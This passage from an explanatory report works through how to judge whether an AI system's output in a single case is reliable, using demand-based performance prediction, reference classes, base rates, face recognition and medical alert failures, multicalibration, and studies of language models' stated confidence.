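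Combining the four chances into one is harder. If the item requires all four abilities, strength in the third can't make up for weakness in the second, so the overall chance is at most 12%. Averaging would hide that weakness, since the ordinary average of the four is 67% and even the geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 52%. When Zhou and colleagues tried several such formulas on real models, the best had an average AUROC of 0.76, but its predicted chances were off by about 11 percentage points. They got better results by training a program to combine the chances.

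### How well the predictions work

An assessor is a program that takes the grades for an item and estimates the chance that a particular model will answer it correctly. The researchers trained one for each of the 15 models and tested it on new items from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of its training, and on whole benchmarks left out of its training. They compared it with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a simpler program that used numerical summaries of the words. The Nature version adds a comparison with a much cruder method, in which GPT-4o rated each item's difficulty from 1 to 5.

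The table gives the average AUROC for each, with the calibration error in brackets. This error is the typical gap, in percentage points, between the predicted chance of success and the actual share correct.

| Prediction based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand grades (ADeLe) | 0.84 (1) | 0.81 (2) | 0.75 (4) |
| Question text, read by a language model | 0.84 (4) | 0.79 (8) | 0.69 (12) |
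| Numerical summary of the words | 0.81 (3) | 0.74 (5) | 0.48 (11) |
| Difficulty rating from 1 to 5 | 0.73 (under 1) | 0.70 (4) | 0.70 (9) |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The AUROC figures for ADeLe come from the 2025 preprint, and those in the Nature version differ by at most 0.001.

On familiar tasks, the language model that read the questions did as well as ADeLe. It did worse on new benchmarks, probably because it had learned features of particular tests, while the demand grades mean the same thing on every test. The crude difficulty rating did surprisingly well on new benchmarks, achieving about four fifths of ADeLe's improvement over chance. This suggests that much of an item's risk comes from its overall difficulty.

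Some of ADeLe's success comes from how people write tests. An assessor that used only an item's unusualness, length and guessability had an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks. Those features may be less useful for a task such as a doctor's letter, which is not a multiple-choice question. But an assessor without those three scores reached 0.73 on new benchmarks, so the method does not depend on them.

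Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of a method the company's researchers helped develop, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. That figure may be the AUROC, which in the preprint was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B, on familiar tasks rather than new ones. If it is accuracy, it is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o got 71% of the items right and predicting success every time would therefore be 71% accurate.

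### What an AUROC of 0.75 is worth

With an AUROC of 0.75, the assessor ranks a correct output above a wrong one three times out of four. Someone judging a single output has no second one to compare it with, so converting the AUROC into a chance of error helps.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and an assessor flags the 200 it considers most likely to be wrong. If its scores for correct and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, the errors fall roughly like this:

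| AUROC | Errors among the 200 flagged | Errors among the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| 0.75 | 50 (25%) | 50 (6%) |
| 0.84 | 65 (32%) | 35 (4%) |

At 0.75, a flag raises the chance that an output is wrong from 10% to 25%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 6%. This helps an agency that can check only 200 outputs, since it will find 50 errors by checking flagged outputs instead of 20 by checking outputs chosen at random. For a person with one flagged output, the flag is a reason to look more closely, but the output is still three times as likely to be right as wrong. Half of all errors are in outputs with no flag.

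### Where the method is weakest

All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and the newer kinds were harder to predict. The AUROC for predicting GPT-4o fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while for the reasoning model o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Today's leading models work more like o1, so 0.71 is probably the better guide to how well the method would do now. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to gaps in the test items, including a shortage of very hard ones. The best models often succeeded even at level 5, so the assessor could expect them to fail on few items. The researchers suggest adding levels from 5 to 10. They expect more varied items to make predictions on new benchmarks as good as those on familiar tasks, but they have not shown this.

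The items are also all text, and few require a system to act, see what happens and adapt. ADeLe in its current form therefore can't grade a scanned letter or predict how an agent will handle a long series of steps. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) takes a similar approach to coding agents, using features such as how easy it is to check the work.

Another concern is that a language model applies the rubrics. The choice among capable models matters little. The AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.74 with DeepSeek-V3 as the grader and 0.71 with a much smaller Llama model. But two language models can agree because they make the same mistake. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) found that when a language model labelled 378 course questions it had written as easy, medium or hard, the labels mostly reflected the length of the text and the model's own tags for the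 type of thinking required. That model had no detailed rubrics, so the result is stronger evidence against quick ratings than against ADeLe.

The grades also miss some kinds of failure. Two wordings of a question normally get the same grades, even if a model answers only one correctly. The question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash would probably get low grades for most demands, yet most of the models Wunderlich tested got it wrong.

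### Matching systems to jobs

ADeLe can grade only written items, and most jobs have no collection of them. Prunty and colleagues therefore ask workers what their tasks require. They first profile AI systems on 19,535 graded benchmark items, using eight broad capabilities such as knowledge of facts, language and planning. In their study, 410 employees each picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, the employees divided 100 points among the five capabilities they thought it needed most. A system's suitability for an activity is then

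log suitability = sum of (share of points for a capability × the system's level on it)

where the levels are on a logarithmic scale. Across the six systems in the study, the average level was 5.59 for knowledge of facts, 4.02 for language and 1.99 for planning. Suppose workers gave these three capabilities 60, 30 and 10 points for one activity, and 10, 30 and 60 for another. The average system would score about 4.8 on the first and 3.0 on the second, so the first looks like the better one to try with AI.

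A score of 4.8 does not correspond to any particular chance of success. The points show how important a capability is to the work, but not how much of it the work requires. For example, reading a two-line typed letter depends almost entirely on language ability but requires very little of it. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a system may use different capabilities from a person to do the same job.

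The evidence for the method is still thin. In a simulation of 20 systems with known profiles, the estimated suitability rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones. But the simulation used the method's own assumptions, so it shows only that the calculation works if they are true. Employees recruited through companies and those recruited online gave similar weightings, which suggests that the weightings reflect the work and not just who answered. Nobody has yet compared the scores with how well the systems do the jobs. One system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came first for all 18 activities, so in this study the method distinguished between systems better than between tasks. The researchers recommend using the method to choose what to pilot, but say that a pilot is still needed.

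### A rougher estimate without these tools

Someone without graded items or an assessor can still find the nearest tested task, list how the new task differs from it, and try the system on cases with known answers. Suppose the agency in our example wants its system to read hospital tables of a patient's appointments, and nobody has tested it on them. The nearest tested task is reading typed letters, and the system reads 98% of those correctly.

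The nearest task should make similar demands, and a shared name is a poor guide to whether it does. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on some tests of "reasoning" and below 15% on others. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that the ADeLe study found that benchmarks often test abilities their designers did not intend. If the system has no record on a similar task, its overall performance is a fair first guess at its reliability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single general factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Overall performance helps in choosing between systems, but not in predicting which outputs will be wrong.

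The list of differences should cover how people use the system as well as the material it reads. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) argues that a score belongs to a whole procedure, including the instructions, the examples supplied and any later checks. For the hospital tables, the list might look like this:

| | Typed letters (tested) | Hospital tables (untested) | Likely effect |
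|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Sentences | Rows and columns | More errors |
| Amount to read | One date | 30 dates | More chances to make an error |
| Instruction | Find the date of diagnosis | List the missed appointments | An extra step that can fail |
| Later check | A caseworker compares the date with the claim form | None | More errors reach the decision |

The second row alone could make a big difference to reliability. Even if the system reads each date in a table with the same 98% reliability as the one in a letter, and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads all 30 correctly is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

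This is only a guess, but the agency can test it with little work. A clerk can run the system on 20 old tables whose dates staff have already confirmed with the hospital, then compare the results. Suppose it reads 17 of the 20 without an error. The estimate is now 85%, with a margin of about 16 points either way. If the true figure were 55%, a result this good would happen less than 1% of the time, so the clerk should discard the guess. Perhaps the errors cluster in a few badly printed tables.

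Like the clerk's earlier check of 100 letters, this test is better at showing that a system is unreliable than at showing that it is reliable. A check of 20 tables has an 88% chance of finding at least one error if the system gets 1 in 10 wrong, but only a 33% chance if it gets 1 in 50 wrong.

A member of the public can do the same on a smaller scale. Before asking a chatbot to explain the refusal letter, the applicant could try it on five old letters that a benefits adviser has already explained. If it gets all five right, its true error rate could still be as high as 45%. But a system that is right 98% of the time has only about a 10% chance of making at least one mistake on five letters, so even one mistake is a good reason to doubt that the chatbot is that reliable.

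The test cases should resemble the task at hand, their answers should not be online, and the questions should not give the answers away. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that models with nearly the same accuracy on a single wording can differ in how reliably they answer when the wording changes, so it is also worth asking about each case in several ways. The clerk should keep the 20 tables and test the system on them again after every update.

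## Moving from the record to the case at hand

A supplier's test on 1,000 letters gives the agency a rate for a group of letters, but the applicant wants to know about one letter. That letter is from a doctor, handwritten, faxed and sent by a particular clinic, so it belongs to several groups, and the system may have a different record on each.

### One letter, many records

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference class problem. Many regard it as a defect only of the theory that equates probability with frequency. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects theories that treat probability as a degree of belief or a physical tendency, at least when those theories give real guidance.

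Hájek's partial answer is that every probability is conditional on something. "The chance that the system read this letter correctly" is incomplete until we add a condition, such as that the letter is handwritten. A rate of 97.5% for all letters therefore doesn't contradict a rate of 88% for handwritten ones. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which rate to act on. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly argues that calling a medical probability the doctor's degree of belief doesn't help until the doctor has decided which objective considerations should determine it.

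The same puzzle arises in the theory of knowledge, where it is called the generality problem. Goldman had noticed that forming a single belief falls under many types of process. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, turned this into an objection to reliabilism as a whole. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree nearby. Smith has used eyesight, which is fairly reliable, and has recognised a tree by the shape of its leaves, which is more reliable. Smith has also identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although here the obstruction is a pane of glass. All three descriptions are true, so reliabilism must specify which one determines how reliable the process was.

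Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must choose types on principle, not case by case to suit a verdict already reached. It must classify beliefs plausibly. It must not covertly bring in a different theory, for example by recognising only the types "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". They looked for a solution in common sense, science and context, and judged the prospects "worse than bleak". Everyday categories, for instance, are too broad. A quick glance is enough to know that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. PhilArchive's summary of the later debate lists no agreed solution.

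Someone judging a single decision does not need a general solution, but the first condition is still good advice. The agency would like to quote 97.5% and the applicant 88%, and each could support its figure with a true description of the letter. It is fairer to decide, before looking at the rates, which features probably affect errors.

### Narrower classes have weaker records

A narrower class resembles the applicant's letter more closely but contains fewer letters. Suppose the supplier tested the system on 950 typed letters and 50 handwritten ones. The last column below gives a 95% interval, a range from a method that includes the true rate about 95 times in 100. (It uses Wilson's method, which suits small samples better than the simple margin given earlier.)

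| Reference class (invented) | Read correctly | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All letters | 975 of 1,000 | 97.5% | 96% to 98% |
| Handwritten letters | 44 of 50 | 88% | 76% to 94% |
| Handwritten letters that came by fax | 5 of 6 | 83% | 44% to 97% |
| This letter | No earlier cases | Unknown | Unknown |

Handwriting clearly matters, since the top of the interval for handwritten letters is below the bottom of the interval for all letters. The record for faxes adds almost nothing. At a rate of 88%, the system would read 5.3 of 6 letters correctly on average, so reading 5 correctly is about what we would expect if faxing made no difference.

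The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, which here means the 88% for handwritten letters. His rule gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the system also read 99 of 100 letters from the applicant's clinic correctly. The applicant's letter is both handwritten and from that clinic, so either figure could apply. Knowing what caused the errors may settle which to use. If nearly all the clinic's letters in the test were typed, the 99% probably reflects the system's accuracy on typed letters, and the 88% is the better guide.

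Statisticians often blend classes instead of choosing one. If faxed letters usually differ little from other handwritten ones, the agency could add 20 imaginary faxed letters, read at the handwritten rate of 88%, to the 6 real ones. The estimate for a faxed letter is then (5 + 17.6) ÷ (6 + 20), or 87%. As the agency tests more faxes, the estimate depends more on their own rate. The number 20 is a judgement about how much such classes tend to differ, so it is worth checking against other pairs of classes.

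### How a 90% accurate system gets one refusal in five wrong

The applicant also belongs to the group of people the system refused, which no test of reading covers. If we leave reading errors aside for now, the system is right about the legal criterion 90% of the time. We assume this rate holds both for applicants who qualify and for those who don't. Of 1,000 applicants, 700 qualify.

| (Invented) | Qualify | Do not qualify | Total |
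|---|---|---|---|
| System awards the allowance | 630 | 30 | 660 |
| System refuses it | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The system refuses 340 people, and 70 of them qualify. About 21% of refusals are therefore wrong, or one in five, compared with fewer than 5% of awards. The general formula is

share of refusals that are wrong = *q*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*b*]

where *q* is the base rate (here, the share of applicants who qualify), *a* is the share of qualifying applicants who get the allowance, and *b* is the share of other applicants whom the system refuses. The result depends heavily on *q*, even when *a* and *b* stay at 90%:

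| Share of applicants who qualify | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 50% |

If nearly everyone who applies qualifies, there are few people for the system to refuse correctly, and half of its refusals are mistakes.

An applicant is unlikely to know *q*, but may be able to work it out from the share of applications the system refuses, *r*. Rearranging the formula for the total number of refusals gives *q* = (*b* − *r*) ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1). With 34% refused, *q* is 0.56 ÷ 0.8, or 70%. This works only if *a* and *b* are roughly right, and they can't be worked out from a single accuracy figure. A system that gives the allowance to 87% of qualifying applicants and refuses 97% of the others is also 90% accurate overall, but 24% of its refusals are wrong.

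For a handwritten letter, reading errors count too. The chance that both steps are right was about 79%. If that figure applies to both groups of applicants, and every misread letter leads to a wrong decision, 38% of refusals are wrong. Reading accuracy, estimated at 88%, could be anywhere from 76% to 94%, which puts the share of wrong refusals between about 30% and 52%. Even 30% is a strong reason to reread the letter.

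### What to compare between the case and the record

These calculations assume that the applicant's case resembles the cases in the record. Five comparisons can reveal whether it does:

- Input quality: the supplier may have tested clean scans, while the applicant's letter is a fax with a fold through one line.
- Subgroup: most letters in the test may describe physical conditions, while this one describes a psychiatric illness.
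- Place: doctors in the region where the supplier ran the test may use a standard form, while local doctors write freely.
- Date: the legal criterion may have changed since the test.
- System version: the agency may have installed an update, or may still be running an older version than the one the supplier tested.

A difference between the case at hand and the cases in the record matters only if it could change the error rate. The colour of the envelope is irrelevant unless it shows which clinic sent the letter. Few records are detailed enough to show how much each difference matters, but researchers have measured the effect of a single difference in some cases in face recognition and medicine.

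### Face recognition outside its test conditions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from companies around the world. The results are excellent for good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the best system in March 2026 at comparing two mugshots missed about one true match in 500, with the threshold set to allow one false match in a million comparisons. A similar system missed about one in 30 when matching a photo from an airport-style kiosk against a collection of visa photos. Nobody has a comparable figure for surveillance stills, because researchers have no large collections of poor photographs of people whose identity and background they know.

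In a June 2026 talk, Patrick Grother of NIST called the range of usable photos the "capture envelope". According to his slides, *Face Recognition* (2026), a search will always succeed, with some caveats, including twins, if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image has few quality problems. Each condition compares the case with the record. Robert Dillon's case failed at least one. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) quotes the complaint's description of the photos as low resolution, with the suspect's face partly in shadow and turned from the camera.

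A bad photo can make the software match the wrong person as well as miss the right one. Grother shows an image of 32 by 24 pixels that gets a high similarity score against a picture of somebody else. Results also depend on the system's version. In the same slides, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly.

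NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches also vary between groups of people, even when the photos are good, while missed matches depend strongly on image quality, such as under-exposed photos of dark-skinned people. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall, then compares photos of strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The Federation of American Scientists reports that for the top system in March 2025, false match rates ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

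The rate for such a narrow group is noisy, for the same reason as the rate for faxed letters, and dividing one noisy rate by another makes the comparison even noisier. Broader groups give steadier figures. Among the ten best systems, West Africans had about 23 times as many false matches as Eastern Europeans on average, and women had 4.6 times as many as men. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation of American Scientists that the gap between racial groups in practice is only about 1.5-fold. The gaps also vary by product, so the relevant record is that of the particular algorithm. NIST (2019) found that the search algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate.

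Base rates matter at least as much. False alarms can be rare when a system reports only candidates above a strict threshold. In one NIST test, about one in 300 searches of 1.6 million mugshots produced a false alarm. But police often search without a threshold, so the software returns a top candidate even when the culprit isn't in the database. If the culprit is in the database in 40% of such searches, the top candidate is wrong in at least 60% of them, however good the software is.

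The American Civil Liberties Union has identified at least 15 people whom US police have arrested on bad facial recognition matches since 2019, according to Reason. One of them, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in custody after a search on a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face, and his case may be the best illustration of poor input. In another case, Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, according to the lawsuit described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Fifteen cases do not give an error rate, because nobody has counted all the arrests that followed a search. New York's police alone made 2,878 such arrests in five years. The count may also miss wrongly arrested people who never found the proof that would clear them.

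A photo line-up, the usual way of confirming a match, can make things worse. The search is designed to find people who look like the culprit, so a witness who sees a false match's photo in a line-up is likely to pick it. The ACLU adds that police choose the other photos to resemble the candidate, not the culprit. In Jalil Richardson's case, the only other investigative step that Reason could find was a photo line-up, which repeated the search's error.

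### A sepsis alert and a chest drain

In a well-known case from medicine, an alert system's record did not transfer from one place to another. Epic, whose software stores patient records for many US hospitals, supplied them with an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the alert on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The alert went off in 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

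Only 7% of the stays involved sepsis, which made an alert even weaker evidence of it. About 12% of the stays with an alert were sepsis cases. A nurse who saw an alert therefore had reason to check the patient again, but the patient probably did not have sepsis. Some of the gap between the two AUROCs may come from different definitions of sepsis. The result also predates 2022, when Epic overhauled the model and, according to the news site STAT, began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients first. That advice implies that the reference class should be defined partly by hospital.

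A record can also mislead within one hospital if it averages over a group that nobody thought to separate. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a system that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.77 for patients without one. The system did worse on untreated patients, whom doctors most need it to find.

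No one could have learned this from the original record, because the labels did not include drains, so a radiologist had to go back and look for them. The invented agency is in the same position if it never recorded which letters came by fax. Even an applicant with a right to the figures for each group can get them only for groups that somebody recorded.

### Calibration for many groups at once

Developers can build some of this checking into the system. The agency's system was right about 160 of the 200 dates it gave at 80% confidence, but a system that is calibrated overall may still be badly calibrated for particular groups. If 150 of the 200 letters were typed and the system dated 130 of them correctly, it was right about 87% of the typed letters but only 60% of the handwritten ones (30 of 50).

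Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stronger standard, multicalibration. Take a collection of groups, which may overlap. A system is multicalibrated if, for every group *S* in the collection and every stated chance *v*,

|*v* − actual share among members of *S* who were given *v*| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. (The formal definition makes an exception for values that very few members receive.) Their motivating example is a lender. If members of a poor community are unlikely to repay on average, a lender could give all of them the same low score. The score would be perfectly calibrated for the community, but it would harm the members who can repay. If the collection includes a group such as members with steady jobs, the lender can no longer do this.

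In outline, the method for achieving it is to find a group whose scores are off, shift them by the average error, and repeat. Lowering the scores for handwritten letters from 80% to 60% reduces the average squared error for that group by 0.2², or 0.04. Correcting a gap *d* in a group that makes up a share *s* of cases reduces the overall squared error by *s* × *d*². That error cannot exceed 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(*sd*²) such corrections and the process must end. Each correction also makes the forecasts more accurate overall, so fairness to groups and accuracy don't conflict here.

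*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this now used at Meta, in which developers list features, such as age and country, and a program finds the groups with the worst errors. It runs on hundreds of models and makes over a million predictions a second. In 24 of 27 live comparisons, it significantly outperformed a standard calibration method. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that guarantees from the standard approach cover only groups that developers specified or the search flagged. Twenty yes-or-no features produce more than a million combinations, but experiments with one leading method used at most three features and 14 to 28 combinations.

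Multicalibration does not guarantee an accurate confidence figure for any one person, however many groups it covers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that protecting every possible group would require essentially perfect predictions, which no one can learn from a small sample. Their guarantee therefore covers only groups that are large enough and that can be identified from the recorded data with limited computation. After correction, the 60% for handwritten letters is accurate for the group as a whole. But all 20 misread letters may have been in pencil, a detail nobody recorded. The system would then have read every letter in ink correctly, and 60% would be far too low for an applicant whose doctor used a pen.

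When two models disagree about many people, the outcomes can show that at least one model is wrong. Suppose one model gives 500 applicants a 90% chance of qualifying and another gives the same people 60%. Whatever share of them qualifies, at least one model must be off by 15 points or more. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein showed in 2023 that developers can use such disagreements to correct the models until they rarely differ by much. But a single applicant provides no average to compare with the forecasts, so two well-tested models can still disagree about that person, and nobody can prove either wrong.

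### Whether a group's record can justify a verdict on one person

Some critics would object to these methods even if the groups were perfect. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, only 499 of whom had paid. The organiser sues one of them for the ticket price, with no evidence except these numbers. There is a 50.1% chance that this person didn't pay, and civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet few people think the organiser should win, and the same argument would succeed against everyone there, including the 499 who paid. People are still uneasy if the share who didn't pay rises to 99%. Lawyers call this the proof paradox, because courts readily accept an eyewitness who may be no more reliable than the statistic.

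The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that all evidence is ultimately statistical. A court believes an eyewitness because people who saw an event clearly are usually right about it. On this account, the discomfort is a prejudice against numbers, and a court that ignores a good statistic will make more mistakes. The argument is persuasive about accuracy, but it doesn't explain why nearly everyone distinguishes the two cases.

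Judith Jarvis Thomson tried to explain this in 1986 by arguing that individual evidence has a causal connection to the fact. For example, a witness reports a gatecrasher because the person climbed the fence. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that good evidence is sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different if the claim were false. The ticket count at the rodeo is not sensitive, because it would be almost exactly the same if the person had paid. The three connect sensitivity to incentives, since people have less reason to buy a ticket if courts will treat them the same either way.

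Sensitivity distinguishes fairly well between automated decisions. The agency's system reads the applicant's letter, so a different letter would probably have produced a different reading. A forecast from age and postcode would have been the same whatever the applicant had done. A face search falls in between. With a clear photo and the culprit in the database, a different culprit would have produced a different result. But in Dillon's case the search depended only on whose portrait most resembled a bad photo, and it would have returned Dillon whether or not he had ever been to Jacksonville Beach. The police could have used more sensitive evidence. According to the complaint, licence plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the town within 48 hours of the crime, and officers never asked McDonald's who had placed the suspect's mobile order.

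The objection also applies to the applicant. A one-in-five error rate among refusals does not show that this refusal is wrong, and an applicant who demanded the allowance on that basis would be arguing like the rodeo organiser. But the error rate is a good reason to reread the letter, because rereading produces evidence about this case without deciding anything against anyone.

A US court reached a similar position on face recognition. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspect cheque in Florence, Kentucky. A detective ran his face through an AI system, which led to the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio, of Nebraska, the following January. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's lawsuit against the detective proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over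 Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". As Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* explains, the judge ruled on the written claims before considering any evidence, so a trial may still find that the detective had other grounds. The ruling also leaves police free to use a match as a lead.

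## What the system's confidence, repeated answers and explanations add

In the invented example, 70 of the system's 340 refusals are wrong, so an applicant who knows nothing else about a refusal should put the chance of an error at 21%. The applicant may have reason to change that figure if the system attaches low confidence to the refusal, gives a different answer when run again, or explains the refusal in a way that doesn't fit the letter. How far such a sign should move the 21% depends on how much more often it occurs with wrong refusals than with right ones.

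### Updating the record with a low-confidence mark

Suppose the agency's system marks some decisions as low-confidence. Senior caseworkers review past refusals and find that the system marked 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. For the 340 refusals, this gives:

| (Invented) | Wrong refusals | Right refusals | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 42 | 54 | 96 | 44% |
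| High confidence | 28 | 216 | 244 | 11% |
| All refusals | 70 | 270 | 340 | 21% |

A low-confidence refusal is about twice as likely to be wrong as refusals in general. It is still more likely to be right than wrong, because the system makes far more correct refusals than wrong ones. The system did not mark 28 of the 70 errors as low-confidence.

The same result is quicker to reach with odds, which here means the number of wrong refusals divided by the number of right ones:

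odds after the sign = odds before it × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = share of wrong outputs with the sign ÷ share of right outputs with it

The odds of an error before seeing the system's confidence are 70 ÷ 270, or 0.26. A low-confidence mark has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, which raises the odds to 0.78. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 44%. A high-confidence mark has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, which lowers the odds to 0.13 and the probability to 11%. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged.

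The likelihood ratio can also be applied to a different starting error rate. About 38% of refusals based on handwritten letters are wrong, and the same marks would change that to 65% or 23%. This assumes that the marks work as well for handwriting, which they may not. If they reflect only how close the case is to the legal criterion, a system can misread a date, apply the criterion to it and still report high confidence.

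Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two signs gives their combined ratio only if neither sign predicts the other among wrong refusals or among right ones. Two such signs with a ratio of 3 each would raise the 21% to 70%. If the second sign appears exactly when the first does, the probability stays at the 44% that the first sign gives alone.

The marks in this example have an AUROC of 0.70. Several of the real models below do worse than that.

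### How confident models are, and how often they are right

A language model's stated confidence is the number it gives when asked how sure it is. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

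In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine contracts in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could do only half of them. Every model kept predicting success too often, even after repeated failures, but the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and so earned more.

In the third experiment, models worked on longer programming tasks and gave a new confidence estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. High confidence at the end of a long task is therefore weaker evidence of success than it seems.

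Four studies from 2026 tested newer models on very different tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then had the same model review each finished attempt. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez asked questions about a folder of made-up financial documents. *Frontier models need only one text* tested whether models could name the author of a text. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, a model estimated its chances of settling 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis.

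| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Share right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Software tasks | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Software tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Financial documents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 83% | Sánchez |
| Financial documents | Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 89% | Sánchez |
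| Naming an author | Gemini 4 Argon | 22% | 15% | *Frontier models need only one text* |
| Naming an author | Claude Opus 5.5 | 15% | 17% | *Frontier models need only one text* |
| Naming an author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% | *Frontier models need only one text* |
| Open conjectures | One frontier model | 62% | 10% | *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* |

(The figures for financial documents come from the easier version of that test, in which the folder held only the relevant documents.)

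The largest gaps are on tasks where the models mostly fail. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. One explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. If so, an agency that checks its system's calibration on clear letters will learn little about its calibration on bad faxes.

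Some of the newest models are much better calibrated. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested models on labelling texts for social scientists and found a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of about 7 percentage points for three recent Claude models, and more than 15 points for 16 other language models. Not all new models are well calibrated, though. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored 15 models by the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.19. Five models did worse than that, and the worst was one of Google's newest. Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best score and tended to be underconfident.

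### Whether confidence picks out the errors

An applicant with one refusal needs to know whether low confidence makes an error more likely, and good calibration isn't enough to show that. In Sánchez's results, Claude Fable 5 gave less than 90% confidence on 26 of its 123 answers, and 8 of those were wrong. Of the other 97, only 5 were wrong. Wrong answers were about 3.8 times as likely as correct ones to have confidence below 90%, a likelihood ratio slightly better than that of the marks in the invented example. GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence on all 123 of its answers, including 21 wrong ones, so the same cut-off can't separate its wrong answers from its correct ones. These numbers are approximate, because Sánchez asked only 41 questions, three times each, and the grading program marked some correct answers wrong.

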